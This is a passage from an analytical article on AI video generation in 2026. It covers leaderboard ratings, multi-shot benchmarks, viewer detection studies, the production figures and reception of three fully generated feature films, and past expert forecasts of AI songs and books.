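| Leaderboard | Models | Votes | Top rating | OpenAI's best rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, 12 January | 28 | 111,314 | 1,370 | 1,341 |
| Arena, 6 March | 37 | 246,783 | 1,381 | 1,367 |
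| Arena, 12 May | 39 | 420,893 | 1,457 | 1,368 |
| Arena, 1 December | 51 | 983,988 | 1,541 | 1,368 |

The last column is a rough check on whether the scale itself shifted. OpenAI's best rating hardly changed after March, although 14 models joined the list, so the rise at the top was probably a real improvement over the older models. The top rating rose 160 points between March and December. By the rating formula, December's leader, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, would win about 72% of votes against March's leader.

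The top rating rose in jumps. It gained 76 points in the two months to 12 May, when models from ByteDance and Alibaba overtook Google's, and 84 points in the six and a half months after that. A year of ratings is too short to tell whether progress is slowing.

The change is larger over a longer period. OpenAI's lowest entry in March, which appears from its position to be the original Sora of 2024, had a rating of 1,071. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash would be expected to beat it in about 94% of votes. This figure is an extrapolation, because the formula links the two models through many comparisons between models of intermediate quality.

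Prices fell as well. On Arena's December list, the median clip cost $0.70 from Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and $3.20 from Veo 3.1, which scored 177 points lower. Lower prices help filmmakers who expect to discard most of the clips they generate.

None of these numbers measures how far generated video is from studio work. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so a site can add the same number to all of them without changing any prediction. Artificial Analysis made a similar change. In June 2026, its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* fixed ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 Pro at 1,000 points and rated Kling 3.0 Pro, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, at 1,093. The leaderboard now fixes Kling 3.0 Pro at 1,000, so that model's rating has fallen by 93 points even though the model is no worse.

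Percentages of a rating are meaningless for the same reason. Arena describes the best open model, MiniMax H3, as having "95% of the frontier score", but adding 1,000 points to every rating would change that figure to 97%. The 85-point gap between MiniMax H3 and the leading model is more useful, because it means that MiniMax H3 would lose about 62% of votes against the leader.

Both sites compare models only with other models. As Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes about a related leaderboard for programming, a model's score reflects its match-ups against the others in the pool. A top rating of 1,541 therefore doesn't show whether a model's clips are far worse than studio shots or just as good. Entering studio shots in the pool under the same conditions would test this, though only for ten-second clips. If the studio shots won three votes in four against the best model, their rating would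 be 191 points higher than the model's.

The sites also change their tests. Artificial Analysis retires prompts that no longer distinguish between the models, which keeps the ranking informative but means that voters don't judge the same task from year to year. The company also spreads its prompts evenly over ten uses, so live-action film has the same weight as animation and games (a single category), advertising, app design or social media clips.

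Sound can change how video models rank. In June, Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.0 led ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 by 84 points when voters judged silent clips, but the two were level when the clips had sound.

### Stories told in many shots

In 2026 researchers published several benchmarks for video with cuts and a story. Most test whether the same people and places reappear correctly. *EntityBench* (2026) lists which characters and objects should appear in each shot and scores each one separately. *CineWeaver* (2026) supplies reference images of the people and settings and includes a small test of very long sequences. *ViMax* (2026) uses stories that test consistency in different ways, such as with a recurring background or several people interacting.

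Other benchmarks put more weight on the story. *Advancing Narrative Long Video Generation via Training-Free Identity-Aware Memory* (2026) introduces NarraStream-Bench, which gives the model new instructions every ten seconds and scores how well it follows them while staying consistent with what came before. *Multi-Grid Post-Training for Long-Form Multi-Shot Video Generation* (2026) checks whether every event in the script appears and in the right order. The most ambitious is CineScope, from *CineForge* (2026), which evaluates complete episodes for cause and effect, pacing and character development.

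| Benchmark | Test material | Length of each video |
|---|---|---|
| MSVBench | 20 stories | About 14 shots on average |
| ViMax-Bench | 35 stories | 8 to 16 shots |
| *CineWeaver*, long test | 15 sets of prompts | More than 30 shots, over a minute |
| *EntityBench* | 140 episodes | Up to 50 shots |
| NarraStream-Bench | 324 scripts | 60 seconds, in six segments |
| *Multi-Grid Post-Training* | 89 stories | A short story in several events |
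| CineScope | 100 scripts | A complete episode |

Fifty shots are less than 4% of the 1,395 in a typical feature. A system that can keep a character consistent for a minute may have no way to do so for an hour.

MSVBench offers the clearest scores because human raters gave them. Veo 3.1 averaged 4.11 out of 5 and Sora 2 averaged 4.06, while the best of the other 18 systems averaged 3.43. Veo 3.1 scored 4.51 for matching the story, 4.29 for picture quality, 3.97 for motion and 3.68 for consistency. Consistency was also Sora 2's lowest score. The raters saw only generated videos, so we don't know how they would have scored a professional short film.

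Systems in which AI agents divide up the work of a film crew did worse. The best of those tested, AniMaker, averaged 3.17, and MovieAgent, which tries to automate film production from a script, averaged 1.36. The ratings may understate the quality of these systems' planning, because raters judged only the resulting video, which also depends on the video model each system uses.

*PersonaShot* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a larger test of about 1,000 sequences. It followed people within a shot, across a cut and over a whole sequence, using 16 measures that ranged from physical continuity to changes of emotion. Leading models had different strengths, but they were clearly better at producing good-looking pictures than at keeping a person consistent from shot to shot.

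ViMax-Bench measures continuity by using a neural network to summarise each shot and then calculating how similar every pair of shots in the story is. A video might therefore score highly only because all of it is set in one room.

### Can viewers tell generated clips from filmed ones?

Unlike the ratings, experiments in which viewers judge real and generated clips have a human standard. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 clips, half of them real, to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production. The clips lasted about 8 to 12 seconds and had no sound, and viewers could replay them as often as they liked. Of all answers, 60% were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

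The average hides large differences between the kinds of clip.

| Kind of clip | Share of answers calling it AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Still image set in motion | 79% |
| Real footage extended beyond the edges of its frame | 49% |
| Video made from text alone, by Google's Veo 3 | 43% |
| Real footage | 36% |

Viewers were only seven percentage points more likely to suspect a Veo 3 clip of being AI-generated than a real one. They did somewhat better with film-style scenes, recognising 55% of the clips generated from text. With landscapes and other natural settings, they mistook real footage for AI about half the time.

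Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that viewers tended to assume clips were synthetic. Their figures support this for natural scenery but not overall, since viewers called somewhat less than half of all the clips AI-generated. The comparison between techniques is also uncertain, because each technique had only six clips and the researchers used different models for different techniques. The poor result for animated still images may therefore be due to the model rather than the technique.

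In a much larger test, people could tell generated videos from real ones more often. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) covers 17,850 videos, about nine tenths of them generated by nine sources. Three reviewers judged each video and could consult a sheet of 16 frames. They recognised 60.3% of the generated videos and wrongly suspected 22.8% of the real ones. That gap of 37.5 points is far wider than the one for Veo 3 in the smaller experiment. However, the videos showed crises, footage of which has little in common with a lit and rehearsed film scene, and recognition varied greatly between generators.

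*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the gaze of 40 people as they watched 80 videos, half of them generated, and found the same gaze patterns for both kinds. However, the videos contained no human faces, and film audiences watch faces most closely.

### From ten seconds to a hundred minutes

Even if a generated clip passes for real, a whole film might not. Suppose a viewer judges each shot independently and suspects 43% of generated shots and 36% of filmed ones, which matches the seven-point gap for Veo 3. From a single shot, the viewer could tell generated from filmed only slightly better than by chance. But over a feature of 1,395 shots, the viewer would suspect about 600 shots in a generated film and about 502 in a filmed one. Chance would typically shift either count by only about 18, so the viewer could nearly always tell which film was generated.

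The calculation is crude, because a seven-point gap measured on six clips might really be twenty points or zero, and because a viewer who distrusts one shot will look harder at the next. But small flaws do add up, and tests of single clips can't detect inconsistencies between shots, such as a scar that moves to the other cheek after a cut.

However, a film doesn't have to pass for real footage. Pixar films don't, and under the rules of Scott Alexander's one-prompt market, the film need not fool everyone. Detection experiments are best read as evidence about one possible obstacle, visible artificiality, which they suggest is already small for good short clips.

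"Good" matters here because researchers often select the clips. In Sarfraz and colleagues' experiment, designers generated several candidates for each slot and kept the best. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise videos from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, screened its generated clips for realism. It then tested 58 videos on 100 people and used estimates of how hard each was to classify when choosing the final 42. This is sensible for a psychology experiment, but the resulting accuracy applies to the selected clips, not to a model's usual output.

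How much selection matters depends on the event being forecast. Hand-picked clips are a fair guide to how a fully generated feature with a director would look, because the director also keeps the best takes. The quality of a one-prompt film depends instead on the model's ordinary clips and on how well software can recognise the good ones. Artificial Analysis comes closer to testing ordinary clips because, where a model allows it, it fixes the random starting point of each generation, so nobody can try many starting points and submit the best result.

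### Which abilities are improving

The look of a single clip has improved fastest, as shown by both the voting results and tests by journalists. The journalists tested whether video models could generate people dancing in late 2024 and again in January 2026. For the second test, described in The Markup's *How We Tested AI Generated Dance Videos* (2026), they had four commercial models each generate nine styles of dance, for a total of 36 videos. The dancers were convincingly lifelike. About a third of the videos still had odd limbs or movements, or people whose appearance changed between frames, but such faults were much rarer and milder than in the first test.

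None of the 36 clips showed the dance the journalists had asked for. For a film this may be the more serious failure, since a script often requires one particular action, and a superb clip of a different one can't replace it. The sample was small, and the best models of December 2026 are considerably newer than those tested, so a third round of the test would be informative.

Continuity across cuts and the physical effects of actions lag behind picture quality in the 2026 tests, but it is less clear that they are improving slowly. MSVBench's scores cover models from only one point in time, so an ability with a low score could still be improving quickly. To measure the rate of improvement, researchers would have to test newer models on the same stories with the same kind of raters.

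Sound has improved enough that Artificial Analysis now runs separate rankings for clips with a soundtrack, including prompts that require lip movements to match dialogue. These clips also last 10 seconds. MSVBench does not measure sound, so a voice that changes between scenes would not lower a system's score.

The evidence is weakest for acting and storytelling. PersonaShot tracks changes of emotion over a few shots, and CineScope assesses pacing over an episode, but neither tests whether a joke works or whether an audience still cares what happens to a character after an hour. None of these benchmarks has people watch a generated feature and a studio feature under the same conditions. The evidence on AI video at feature length comes from films that people have finished.

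## What have the first fully generated features achieved?

Three fully generated features drew most of the attention in 2026. They run up to 100 minutes, but none has yet found a large audience or won general praise from critics. People wrote and edited all three films and selected the generated footage.

*Hell Grind* is an action fantasy about four street thieves whose failed heist opens a portal to the underworld. Higgsfield, a San Francisco company that sells access to AI video tools, made it to show what its platform can do. *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, from the Chinese studio Bona Film Group, is a science fiction film about an archaeologist who must save a future world enslaved by AI. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is an anthology set in a dystopian future. Its director, Zack London, built a following with AI shorts on the YouTube channel Gossip Goblin and made the film with the AI studio Fable.

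| Film | Length or form | People | Production time | First public showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hell Grind* | 95 minutes | 15 | Two weeks of generation, plus writing and preparation | Cannes, May 2026 |
| *Sanxingdui: Future Past* | 100 minutes | Nearly 100 | More than two years | Chinese cinemas, 23 October 2026 |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | Four linked stories | About 31 | A year | Los Angeles, 4 December 2026 |

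Nearly all of these production figures come from the makers, who have an interest in how impressive they sound.

### Rival claims to be first

CBS News called *Gods Don't Give Gifts* the "first-ever major theatrical release of a fully AI feature". But *Sanxingdui* had opened six weeks earlier, with more than 10,000 screenings scheduled for its first day (Lang, 2026, *China’s First AI Feature Flops At The Chinese Box Office*). *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* (Cheng, 2026) contains the narrower claim that the film would be the first AI-generated film released in US cinemas.

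In the title of its production diary, Higgsfield calls *Hell Grind* the *World's First Ever 80 Minute AI Film*. But if Hooroo Jackson's account of *Window Seat* is right, an AI feature premiered almost three years earlier.

Higgsfield showed *Hell Grind* at a side event in Cannes, as Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* explains. Some headlines also wrongly said that it premiered at the Cannes Film Festival. Selection by the festival would be evidence that its programmers thought the film good, but a company can book its own screening in Cannes whatever the quality.

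### What the two weeks covered

The most quoted claim about any of these films is that 15 people made *Hell Grind* in 14 days for under $500,000. However, Higgsfield's press text, printed in The Philippine Herald's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*, refers to a "14-day generation window", and generation is only one stage of making a film. Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, told Screen International that the execution phase took around two weeks, but that the filmmakers had developed the idea and script over several years.

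Higgsfield's diary also describes a preparation stage, in which the team wrote a script, set up a shared store of material to keep the film consistent across six directors, and divided the shot list among 15 people working in parallel. According to the diary, the team had less than a month until Cannes. The diary also calls the work in progress "Episode 2", which suggests that a first episode already existed. If so, the 14 days may have covered only about 70 of the 95 minutes.

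The budget is equally approximate. Another version of the press text, on the film site JoBlo, describes an 80-minute feature that cost under $500,000, including $400,000 for computing, and gives the same 14-day window. The stated running time later increased by 15 minutes, but every other number stayed the same.

The budget leaves less than $100,000 for everything other than computing, or under $6,700 for each of the 15 people. That could hardly pay for several years of writing. Higgsfield also sells the computing it used, and No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* took the budget to mean what the clips cost, or would cost, on the company's platform. An outside team might pay a different amount. The $50 million figure for a comparable traditional film is Mashrabov's own estimate.

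The film was cheap even if it really cost $5 million, ten times the stated figure. That would still be a tenth of the $50 million Mashrabov gave for a comparable film. It is doubtful, though, that the film is comparable to a production of that size.

### Hours of work

The figures that London gave CBS News for *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, taken literally, make

31 people × 60 hours × 52 weeks ≈ 97,000 hours

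At the same 60 hours a week, the 15 people on *Hell Grind* would have worked 1,800 hours in their two weeks, about 2% as many. Even without sleeping, they would have reached only 5,040.

The true gap is probably smaller. *Hell Grind*'s figure leaves out writing and preparation. According to Camp's *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (2026), London's team included voice actors, composers and foley artists (who make sound effects). A voice actor is unlikely to have needed 60 hours a week for a year. But even a quarter of the 97,000 hours would be 13 times *Hell Grind*'s figure.

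*Sanxingdui* may have taken more work than either. Lang reports Bona's figures as nearly 100 people, more than two years and more than 10 million yuan ($1.5 million). These are hard to reconcile if everyone worked full time, because 10 million yuan spread over 200 person-years is about 50,000 yuan ($7,500) per person per year, with nothing left for computing. Either most of the team worked on the film for much less than two years, or it cost much more than 10 million yuan.

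*Hell Grind* suggests that AI can cut the labour of a feature to a few thousand hours, but judging by the two later films, ambitious teams still spend tens of thousands, perhaps because they keep correcting things that a two-week production has to leave in. It will be easier to judge whether the extra hours made the films better once the same critics have reviewed more than one of them.

Long productions also face the problem that the tools change while the film is being made. *Sanxingdui*'s producer, Qu Jixiaojiang, said the team had substantially reworked the film from beginning to end at least five times, according to Chen (2026), in *China's first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday*. At first the team was finding out whether particular scenes could be made at all, and only later could it concentrate on making them convincing.

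Finished features therefore lag behind the best video models. *Hell Grind* used ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 in the spring of 2026, and the leading models on Arena improved considerably between then and December. A team starting now would have better tools than the teams behind these three films had for most of their production.

### How much footage the makers threw away

For *Hell Grind* it is possible to estimate a shooting ratio. The team generated around 100 hours of material, according to *The AI Movie ‘Hell Grind’ Made Me Feel Something Real* (2026), a report from a New York screening. For 95 finished minutes this gives

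6,000 minutes ÷ 95 minutes ≈ 63

According to Higgsfield's press text, the first 25 minutes took 16,181 generated clips and contain 253 final shots, or about 64 clips per shot.

The two ratios are almost suspiciously close. According to Creative Bloq, each prompt produced about 15 seconds of footage. At that length, the 16,181 clips would run for 67 hours, giving the first 25 minutes a shooting ratio of about 162. The remaining 70 minutes would have come from the other 33 hours, a ratio of only 28. The ratio could have fallen that far if the team learned quickly or ran short of time.

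Another possible explanation is that the average clip lasted about six seconds, the same as the average of the 253 finished shots. Or somebody at the company may have multiplied 64 by 95 minutes and rounded the result from 101 hours to 100, which would make the 100 hours an extrapolation from the first episode rather than a second measurement. The figure of 63 is best read as somewhere in the tens, and possibly above a hundred for the hardest parts.

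*Hell Grind*'s ratio is still two to three times that of Genre.ai's Kalshi advertisement in 2025, which was between 20 and 27, although *Hell Grind*'s makers had a newer model. Scenes with several characters seem to account for some of the waste. Mashrabov told Screen International that there was "definitely a feeling of a slot machine", and that some shots still took hundreds of attempts before the characters stood in the right places and the action worked.

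If the rest of the film had the same pace and share of discarded clips as the first episode, it would contain about 960 shots, chosen from some 61,500 clips. At that rate, the AI judges in a one-prompt system would have to reject more than 98% of its clips, unless the video models improved.

*Sanxingdui*'s makers report more than 1.2 million preliminary images and more than 100 versions of the full film, but these totals can't be converted into a shooting ratio because images are not minutes of video. According to Chen's article, groups of reviewers checked the film frame by frame. Jiang Defu, another of its producers, said that images which looked acceptable on a phone did not necessarily look acceptable on a cinema screen. People who vote on clips in online leaderboards watch them on their own screens, so even the top-ranked model may produce video that isn't good enough for a cinema.

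### What people still did

People wrote most of *Hell Grind*. Its director, Aitore Zholdaskali, wrote the script with Adilkhan Yerzhanov, and Mashrabov said the company used AI only for a few short filler moments, which he thought were noticeably less effective. But the production diary mentions a "custom screenwriting skill". In AI tools, a skill is usually a reusable set of instructions for a language model, so AI may have contributed more to the script than Mashrabov's account implies.

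The team then described the shots in prompts that were typically around 3,000 words long. According to Creative Bloq, these specified the style, camera, lens and lighting, and included phrases such as "no floating props" to make objects follow gravity and inertia. A typical prompt for a single clip of *Hell Grind* therefore had about 18,000 characters, nearly nine times the 2,048 that the Manifold question with the 2022 Hollywood standard allows a person for a whole film.

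Bona divided the work on *Sanxingdui* into 17 professional functions, including art design, cinematography, lighting, sound and editing. TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office* (2026) reports that the film was made with the video platform Vidu, without actors or other cinema professionals. The claim about other professionals contradicts Bona's account, which is more specific and suggests that lighting specialists can still be useful without physical lights.

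*Gods Don't Give Gifts* has human voices and music as well. Takahashi (2026) reports in *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters* that the singer Grimes is in the cast. London described his method to CBS News as a new form of CGI, the computer-generated imagery studios have used for decades. That seems a fair description of all three films, because AI replaced the camera, the set and the visible performers, while people decided most of what appeared on screen.

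### Ticket sales

Of the three, only *Sanxingdui* has a substantial commercial result so far, and it is poor. The film took 1.21 million yuan ($181,000) in its first four days, according to estimates reported by Lang, and about 1.8 million yuan ($270,000) after three weeks, according to TechSpot. Even if all the money from the first four days had come from the 10,000 screenings planned for opening day, those screenings would have averaged only about $18 each in ticket sales.

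The size of the loss depends on the budget, which the filmmakers have described in two ways. Before the release, they told Chen that the film cost over 10 million yuan. The Rundown AI's *‘Gods Don’t Give Gifts’ tests whether audiences want AI films* (2026) reports that the Guardian quoted the producer in November as saying "tens of millions". Both can be true, since a budget of 30 million yuan, for example, would fit either description. Ticket sales equal 18% of a budget of 10 million yuan and 6% of one of 30 million, and cinemas keep part of that money.

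The film had disadvantages besides AI. Chinese box office revenue was down 30% on the previous year, according to TechSpot, and an unfamiliar science-fiction film might have struggled anyway. *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Jiang accepted that the reception was lukewarm but defended the film as an experiment that somebody had to try first.

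Lang compares *Sanxingdui* with *Niu Lai*, a very cheap animated feature that a Chinese director made with his mother as screenwriter. *Niu Lai* earned about 7,700 yuan in its first ten days. After clips of its crude models and stiff animation spread online, people went to see it together, and by late October it had earned 64 million yuan. Lang doesn't draw a general rule about audiences from the two films, and *Niu Lai* was obviously an unusual success. Still, the films show that a hit doesn't need polished images and that spending heavily on trying to achieve them doesn't guarantee one.

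*Gods Don't Give Gifts* has had only a limited run in Los Angeles, which provides little evidence about demand beyond London's existing fans. Its wide release is due on 22 January 2027. According to *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You* (Patton, 2026), Higgsfield does not claim to be a film studio and regards its features as teaching tools. Ticket sales would therefore be a poor measure of whether *Hell Grind* did what the company wanted.

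### What critics complained about

The most detailed reviews are of *Hell Grind*. Three come from people who saw the whole film: JoBlo's *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* (2026), Barlow's *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks* (2026), and the report from the New York screening.

Critics praised the film's visuals most. The New York reviewer called it visually impressive and placed it between a video game and an effects-heavy film like *Planet of the Apes*. JoBlo's critic also compared it to a video game, but as a complaint. He called the eyes the biggest giveaway, though he admitted he might have been fooled at first glance. Barlow found it distracting to keep trying to work out which real stars the characters resembled.

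The critics disagreed about the action scenes. Barlow thought they were often the best part of the film, while JoBlo's critic found them weightless and poorly choreographed, with constant jitter. Smaller movements could also look wrong. New York's reviewer noticed that Roco, the male lead, held a slice of pizza as if he had never seen one before. This fits the benchmark results, in which models handled bodies better than contact between bodies and objects.

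Continuity was better than those benchmarks would suggest. Barlow and JoBlo's critic both found the characters' appearance largely consistent. Human work probably explains this, since the team prepared shared material for its characters in advance and could throw away any clip in which a face had changed. Barlow saw rapid progress, because the films at an AI festival he attended in Venice in 2025 typically ran for about five minutes. Keeping a cast recognisable for 95 minutes is better evidence of progress than length alone, since anyone willing to accept poor results could join clips into a feature years ago.

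The voices were less stable. Two of the three reviewers noticed a character whose accent shifted between British and American. Human voice actors would rarely make this mistake, which may be one reason London used them.

Barlow thought acting was the most serious weakness, because AI still struggled to create believable people. To the New York reviewer, the sadness felt real when Roco looked at a photograph of his kidnapped love interest and remembered their childhood in an orphanage. That feeling disappeared when the characters began to laugh in unison with their eyes wide open. So generated acting can already move a sceptical viewer, at least briefly. The director Chuck Russell told Screen International that he found the characters charming, but his new company is a partner of Higgsfield.

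Every reviewer commented on the script. JoBlo's critic found the dialogue painfully awkward, especially its attempts at American slang, and suspected that it was written by AI or machine-translated. Barlow recalled a character who says "Cool!" when he is about to die. The New York reviewer called the plot passable and Barlow thought it mostly held together, but Patton reports that others criticised it as nonsensical. If people wrote nearly all of the script, as Higgsfield maintains, these faults are little evidence of how well AI can write. They do show that cheap visuals don't make up for weak dialogue.

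None of the three said much about the cutting from shot to shot, but the larger structure did attract comment. JoBlo's critic thought the film resembled a web series, with segments of roughly twenty minutes, and Higgsfield had first planned it as a series. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* also consists of shorter stories. This structure is easier for AI filmmakers because the plot need not build for 100 minutes and, in an anthology, most characters need to stay consistent for only one story. These two films are therefore weaker tests of feature-length storytelling than their running times suggest. *Sanxingdui* tells a single story, which TechSpot called disjointed, though in an article hostile to the whole idea.

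Verdicts on *Hell Grind* ranged from Barlow's "almost hung together" to JoBlo's judgement that it didn't match even the weakest films made by people. According to Notebookcheck, online viewers acknowledged the technical progress but mostly disliked the film. The critic John Bleasdale was also hostile in *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie*, but he judged the film largely by its trailer and objects to AI films on principle.

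There is much less evidence for *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. Camp reports that no professional reviews had appeared by 6 December and quotes three comments from Rotten Tomatoes. One commenter praised the voice actors and the care put into each scene, while another condemned both the visuals and the script. The third found the film mostly beautiful to look at but said it had so little story that it made them sleepy. Camp adds that nobody can be sure the commenters saw the film.

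### Which of the three events has happened

Fully generated features exist, and their makers no longer need to be pioneers working alone. All three films count because "fully generated" refers only to the pictures. None would count if "wholly AI-generated" were read to include the script, and neither would the invented example *Low Tide*.

No one has yet made a film of professional quality from a single prompt, and these productions were not attempts to do so. The hobbyist's Hodgson adaptation came much closer to that method, but its maker considered it a failure as cinema. *Hell Grind* had professional directors and a large computing budget, but still didn't persuade its reviewers that it was as good as a studio film. Even with people in charge, generated features still fall short of the standard that the one-prompt market sets for AI working alone.

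No AI feature has won a large audience or broad critical praise. *Sanxingdui* failed in cinemas. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is due for wide release in January, although the Academy has already ruled it out of the animated feature category. A success would show that people will pay to see generated pictures in a film that 31 people spent a year making, but it would be much weaker evidence about when AI could make such a film without that team.

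## How have forecasts about AI images, songs and books fared?

AI films are too new to have much of a forecasting record, but people have been predicting AI music, pictures and books for longer. AI researchers expected some technical feats years later than they happened, while the predicted dates for hit songs and critical acclaim were too early. This contrast is weak because it depends on a handful of cases, and the best-documented forecast, a bet about AI images, doesn't fit it.

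### A prediction from 1958

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They gave the same deadline for a computer to become world chess champion. The chess prediction, which is easy to score, was off by almost thirty years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

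The music prediction has no such date. By 1957 a computer at the University of Illinois had composed a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*, following rules that its programmers chose. Whether anything like it fulfilled the prediction depends on how many critics have to approve, whether a person may pick out the best passages, and whether the critics know who or what wrote them. If one critic's approval is enough, Simon and Newell could have been right within a year or two. On a more demanding reading they were much too optimistic, since no computer had a reputation as a composer in 1968. Metaculus's question about a critically acclaimed AI film has the same weakness.

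### What AI researchers expected

Later forecasts concerned concrete tasks rather than aesthetic value. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would be able to do 32 such tasks, and 352 people, 21% of those contacted, responded (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, repeated the survey in summer 2022 with nearly identical questions and received 738 responses (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues expanded the survey to six publication venues and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15% (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

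Four of the tasks are close to film-making:

- compose a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, and output it as a finished audio file
- produce a song that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift
- write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list
- watch a short video of a scene and create a realistic video of it from a substantially different angle.

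The last is much like what a film needs when it cuts to another camera position.

Respondents had to say when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A song could therefore be feasible without appearing in any chart, and a laboratory could have the necessary ability without outsiders knowing.

To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three estimates and averaged the curves. Newspapers usually quote the year in which the average reaches 50%. Scott Alexander compared the first two surveys more simply, by taking the median answer. The medians in the table are his figures from *Through a Glass Darkly*.

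| Task | 2016, averaged curves | 2016, median answer | 2022, median answer | 2023, averaged curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 song | 2027 (11.4 years) | 2026 | 2029 | By 2033 |
| Song like a named artist's | 2027 (10.8 years) | 2026 | 2027 | By 2028 |
| *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 (33 years) | 2046 | 2032 | About 2030 |
| Video from a new angle | 2028 (11.6 years) | 2026 | 2027 | By 2033 |

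The two "by 2033" entries are upper limits. Respondents in 2023 expected only a few tasks to take more than ten years, mostly in mathematics, research and physical work, and none of these four tasks was among them.

The median dates for the songs and the new-angle video moved one to three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Alexander suspects that many respondents were not really estimating a date. If "ten years" is a polite way to say that a problem is hard but not hopeless, researchers will give much the same answer whenever someone asks, and the predicted date will keep moving later. Across all 32 tasks, the median forecast moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had given the same number of years both times.

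### The bestseller moves from 2049 to 2030

The bestseller forecast, by contrast, moved earlier with each survey. It was 2049 in the 2016 survey and around 2038 in the 2022 survey, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. By the 2023 survey it was about 2030, according to AI Impacts' summary of the results. The expected wait shrank from 33 years to about 16 and then to about 7.

The exact years are less reliable than the direction. Only 27 people answered the bestseller question in 2016, compared with about 250 for a typical task in 2023. The 2016 survey's date for an AI bestseller also depends on how the answers are averaged. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) took the median of the numbers that define each person's curve and got 2059, while other methods give 2046 or 2049.

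Zhang and colleagues also ran a survey, mostly in late 2019, in which 296 researchers gave usable forecasts. The forecast date for AI writing a bestseller was 2034, about 25 years earlier than the date calculated by the same method from the 2016 survey. The change is more impressive than it looks because the task had become harder. Someone had to have produced such a book with AI and made it public, whereas before it was enough that a laboratory could do so. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language models may explain the earlier date.

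ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and forecasts about writing shifted more than forecasts about songs. Grace and colleagues compared the two years with a method that limits the influence of extreme answers. The forecast for an AI-written bestseller moved about six years closer, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 9.7 years. The forecast for a Top 40 song moved 2.6 years closer, but the interval ran from 1.2 years further away to 6.5 years closer, so that forecast may not have changed.

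The central forecast for an AI bestseller moved 19 years earlier in seven years, to around 2030, so either the 2016 panel's date was far too late or the newer one is far too early. This shows that the 2016 date carried little information, but not that an AI bestseller will arrive around 2030.

### The same question, asked two ways

For each timing question, the researchers asked half the respondents for the year by which a task would have a 50% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half for the chance that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years. The two versions of the question are logically equivalent, so the answers should agree.

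In the 2016 survey, the forecast for a Top 40 song depended on how the question was asked. The median respondent gave the song a 50% chance within ten years when asked for a date, but a 27.5% chance when asked for the probability within ten years. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), a blog post by a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, reports these figures and makes the same comparison for ten of the tasks. Asking for a probability produced a later forecast for five tasks, including the Top 40 song, and an earlier one for two, including the Taylor Swift imitation. It made no difference for the other three.

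The effect appeared again in the 2023 survey, for example in the question about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who gave dates expected an even chance in 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues average the two because they don't know which is more accurate. A forecast of "2027" for a hit song therefore depends partly on how the question was asked, and asking it differently could easily have moved the date by several years.

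### What the 2016 panel got right

The Rethink Priorities post scored the 2016 forecasts against what had happened by February 2023. Its author judged that ten of the 32 tasks had been publicly achieved; the panel had expected about nine. The average Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The score would have been worse if every forecast wait had been 1.5 times longer (0.26) or 1.5 times shorter (0.29).

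Of the four creative tasks, he counted only the new-angle video as achieved. Under his method, each had a forecast 10% chance of being achieved by that point, so the video forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the other three score 0.01 each. The average is again 0.21, nearly all of it from that one bad miss.

Even the panel's miss on new-angle video is disputable. In one table, Alexander lists the task as achieved in 2021, about five years before the panel's median date, but in two other tables in the same article he lists it as not achieved. A model could plausibly have succeeded on a slow pan around a room and failed on a crowded street, and it's unclear from the survey's wording which scenes have to work.

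The task closest to ordinary prose was writing a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. The median forecast in the 2016 survey was 2023, which Alexander scored as exactly right. In February 2023, the Rethink Priorities researcher had scored the task as not yet achieved. A reader of his post asked a history teacher to mark a ChatGPT essay about whaling and the industrial revolution, and it got 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark. The researcher later thought that GPT-4 probably met the standard. The 2016 panel was close by either scoring, whereas the 2022 panel, answering a few months before ChatGPT's release, predicted 2025.

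### Songs and novels since then

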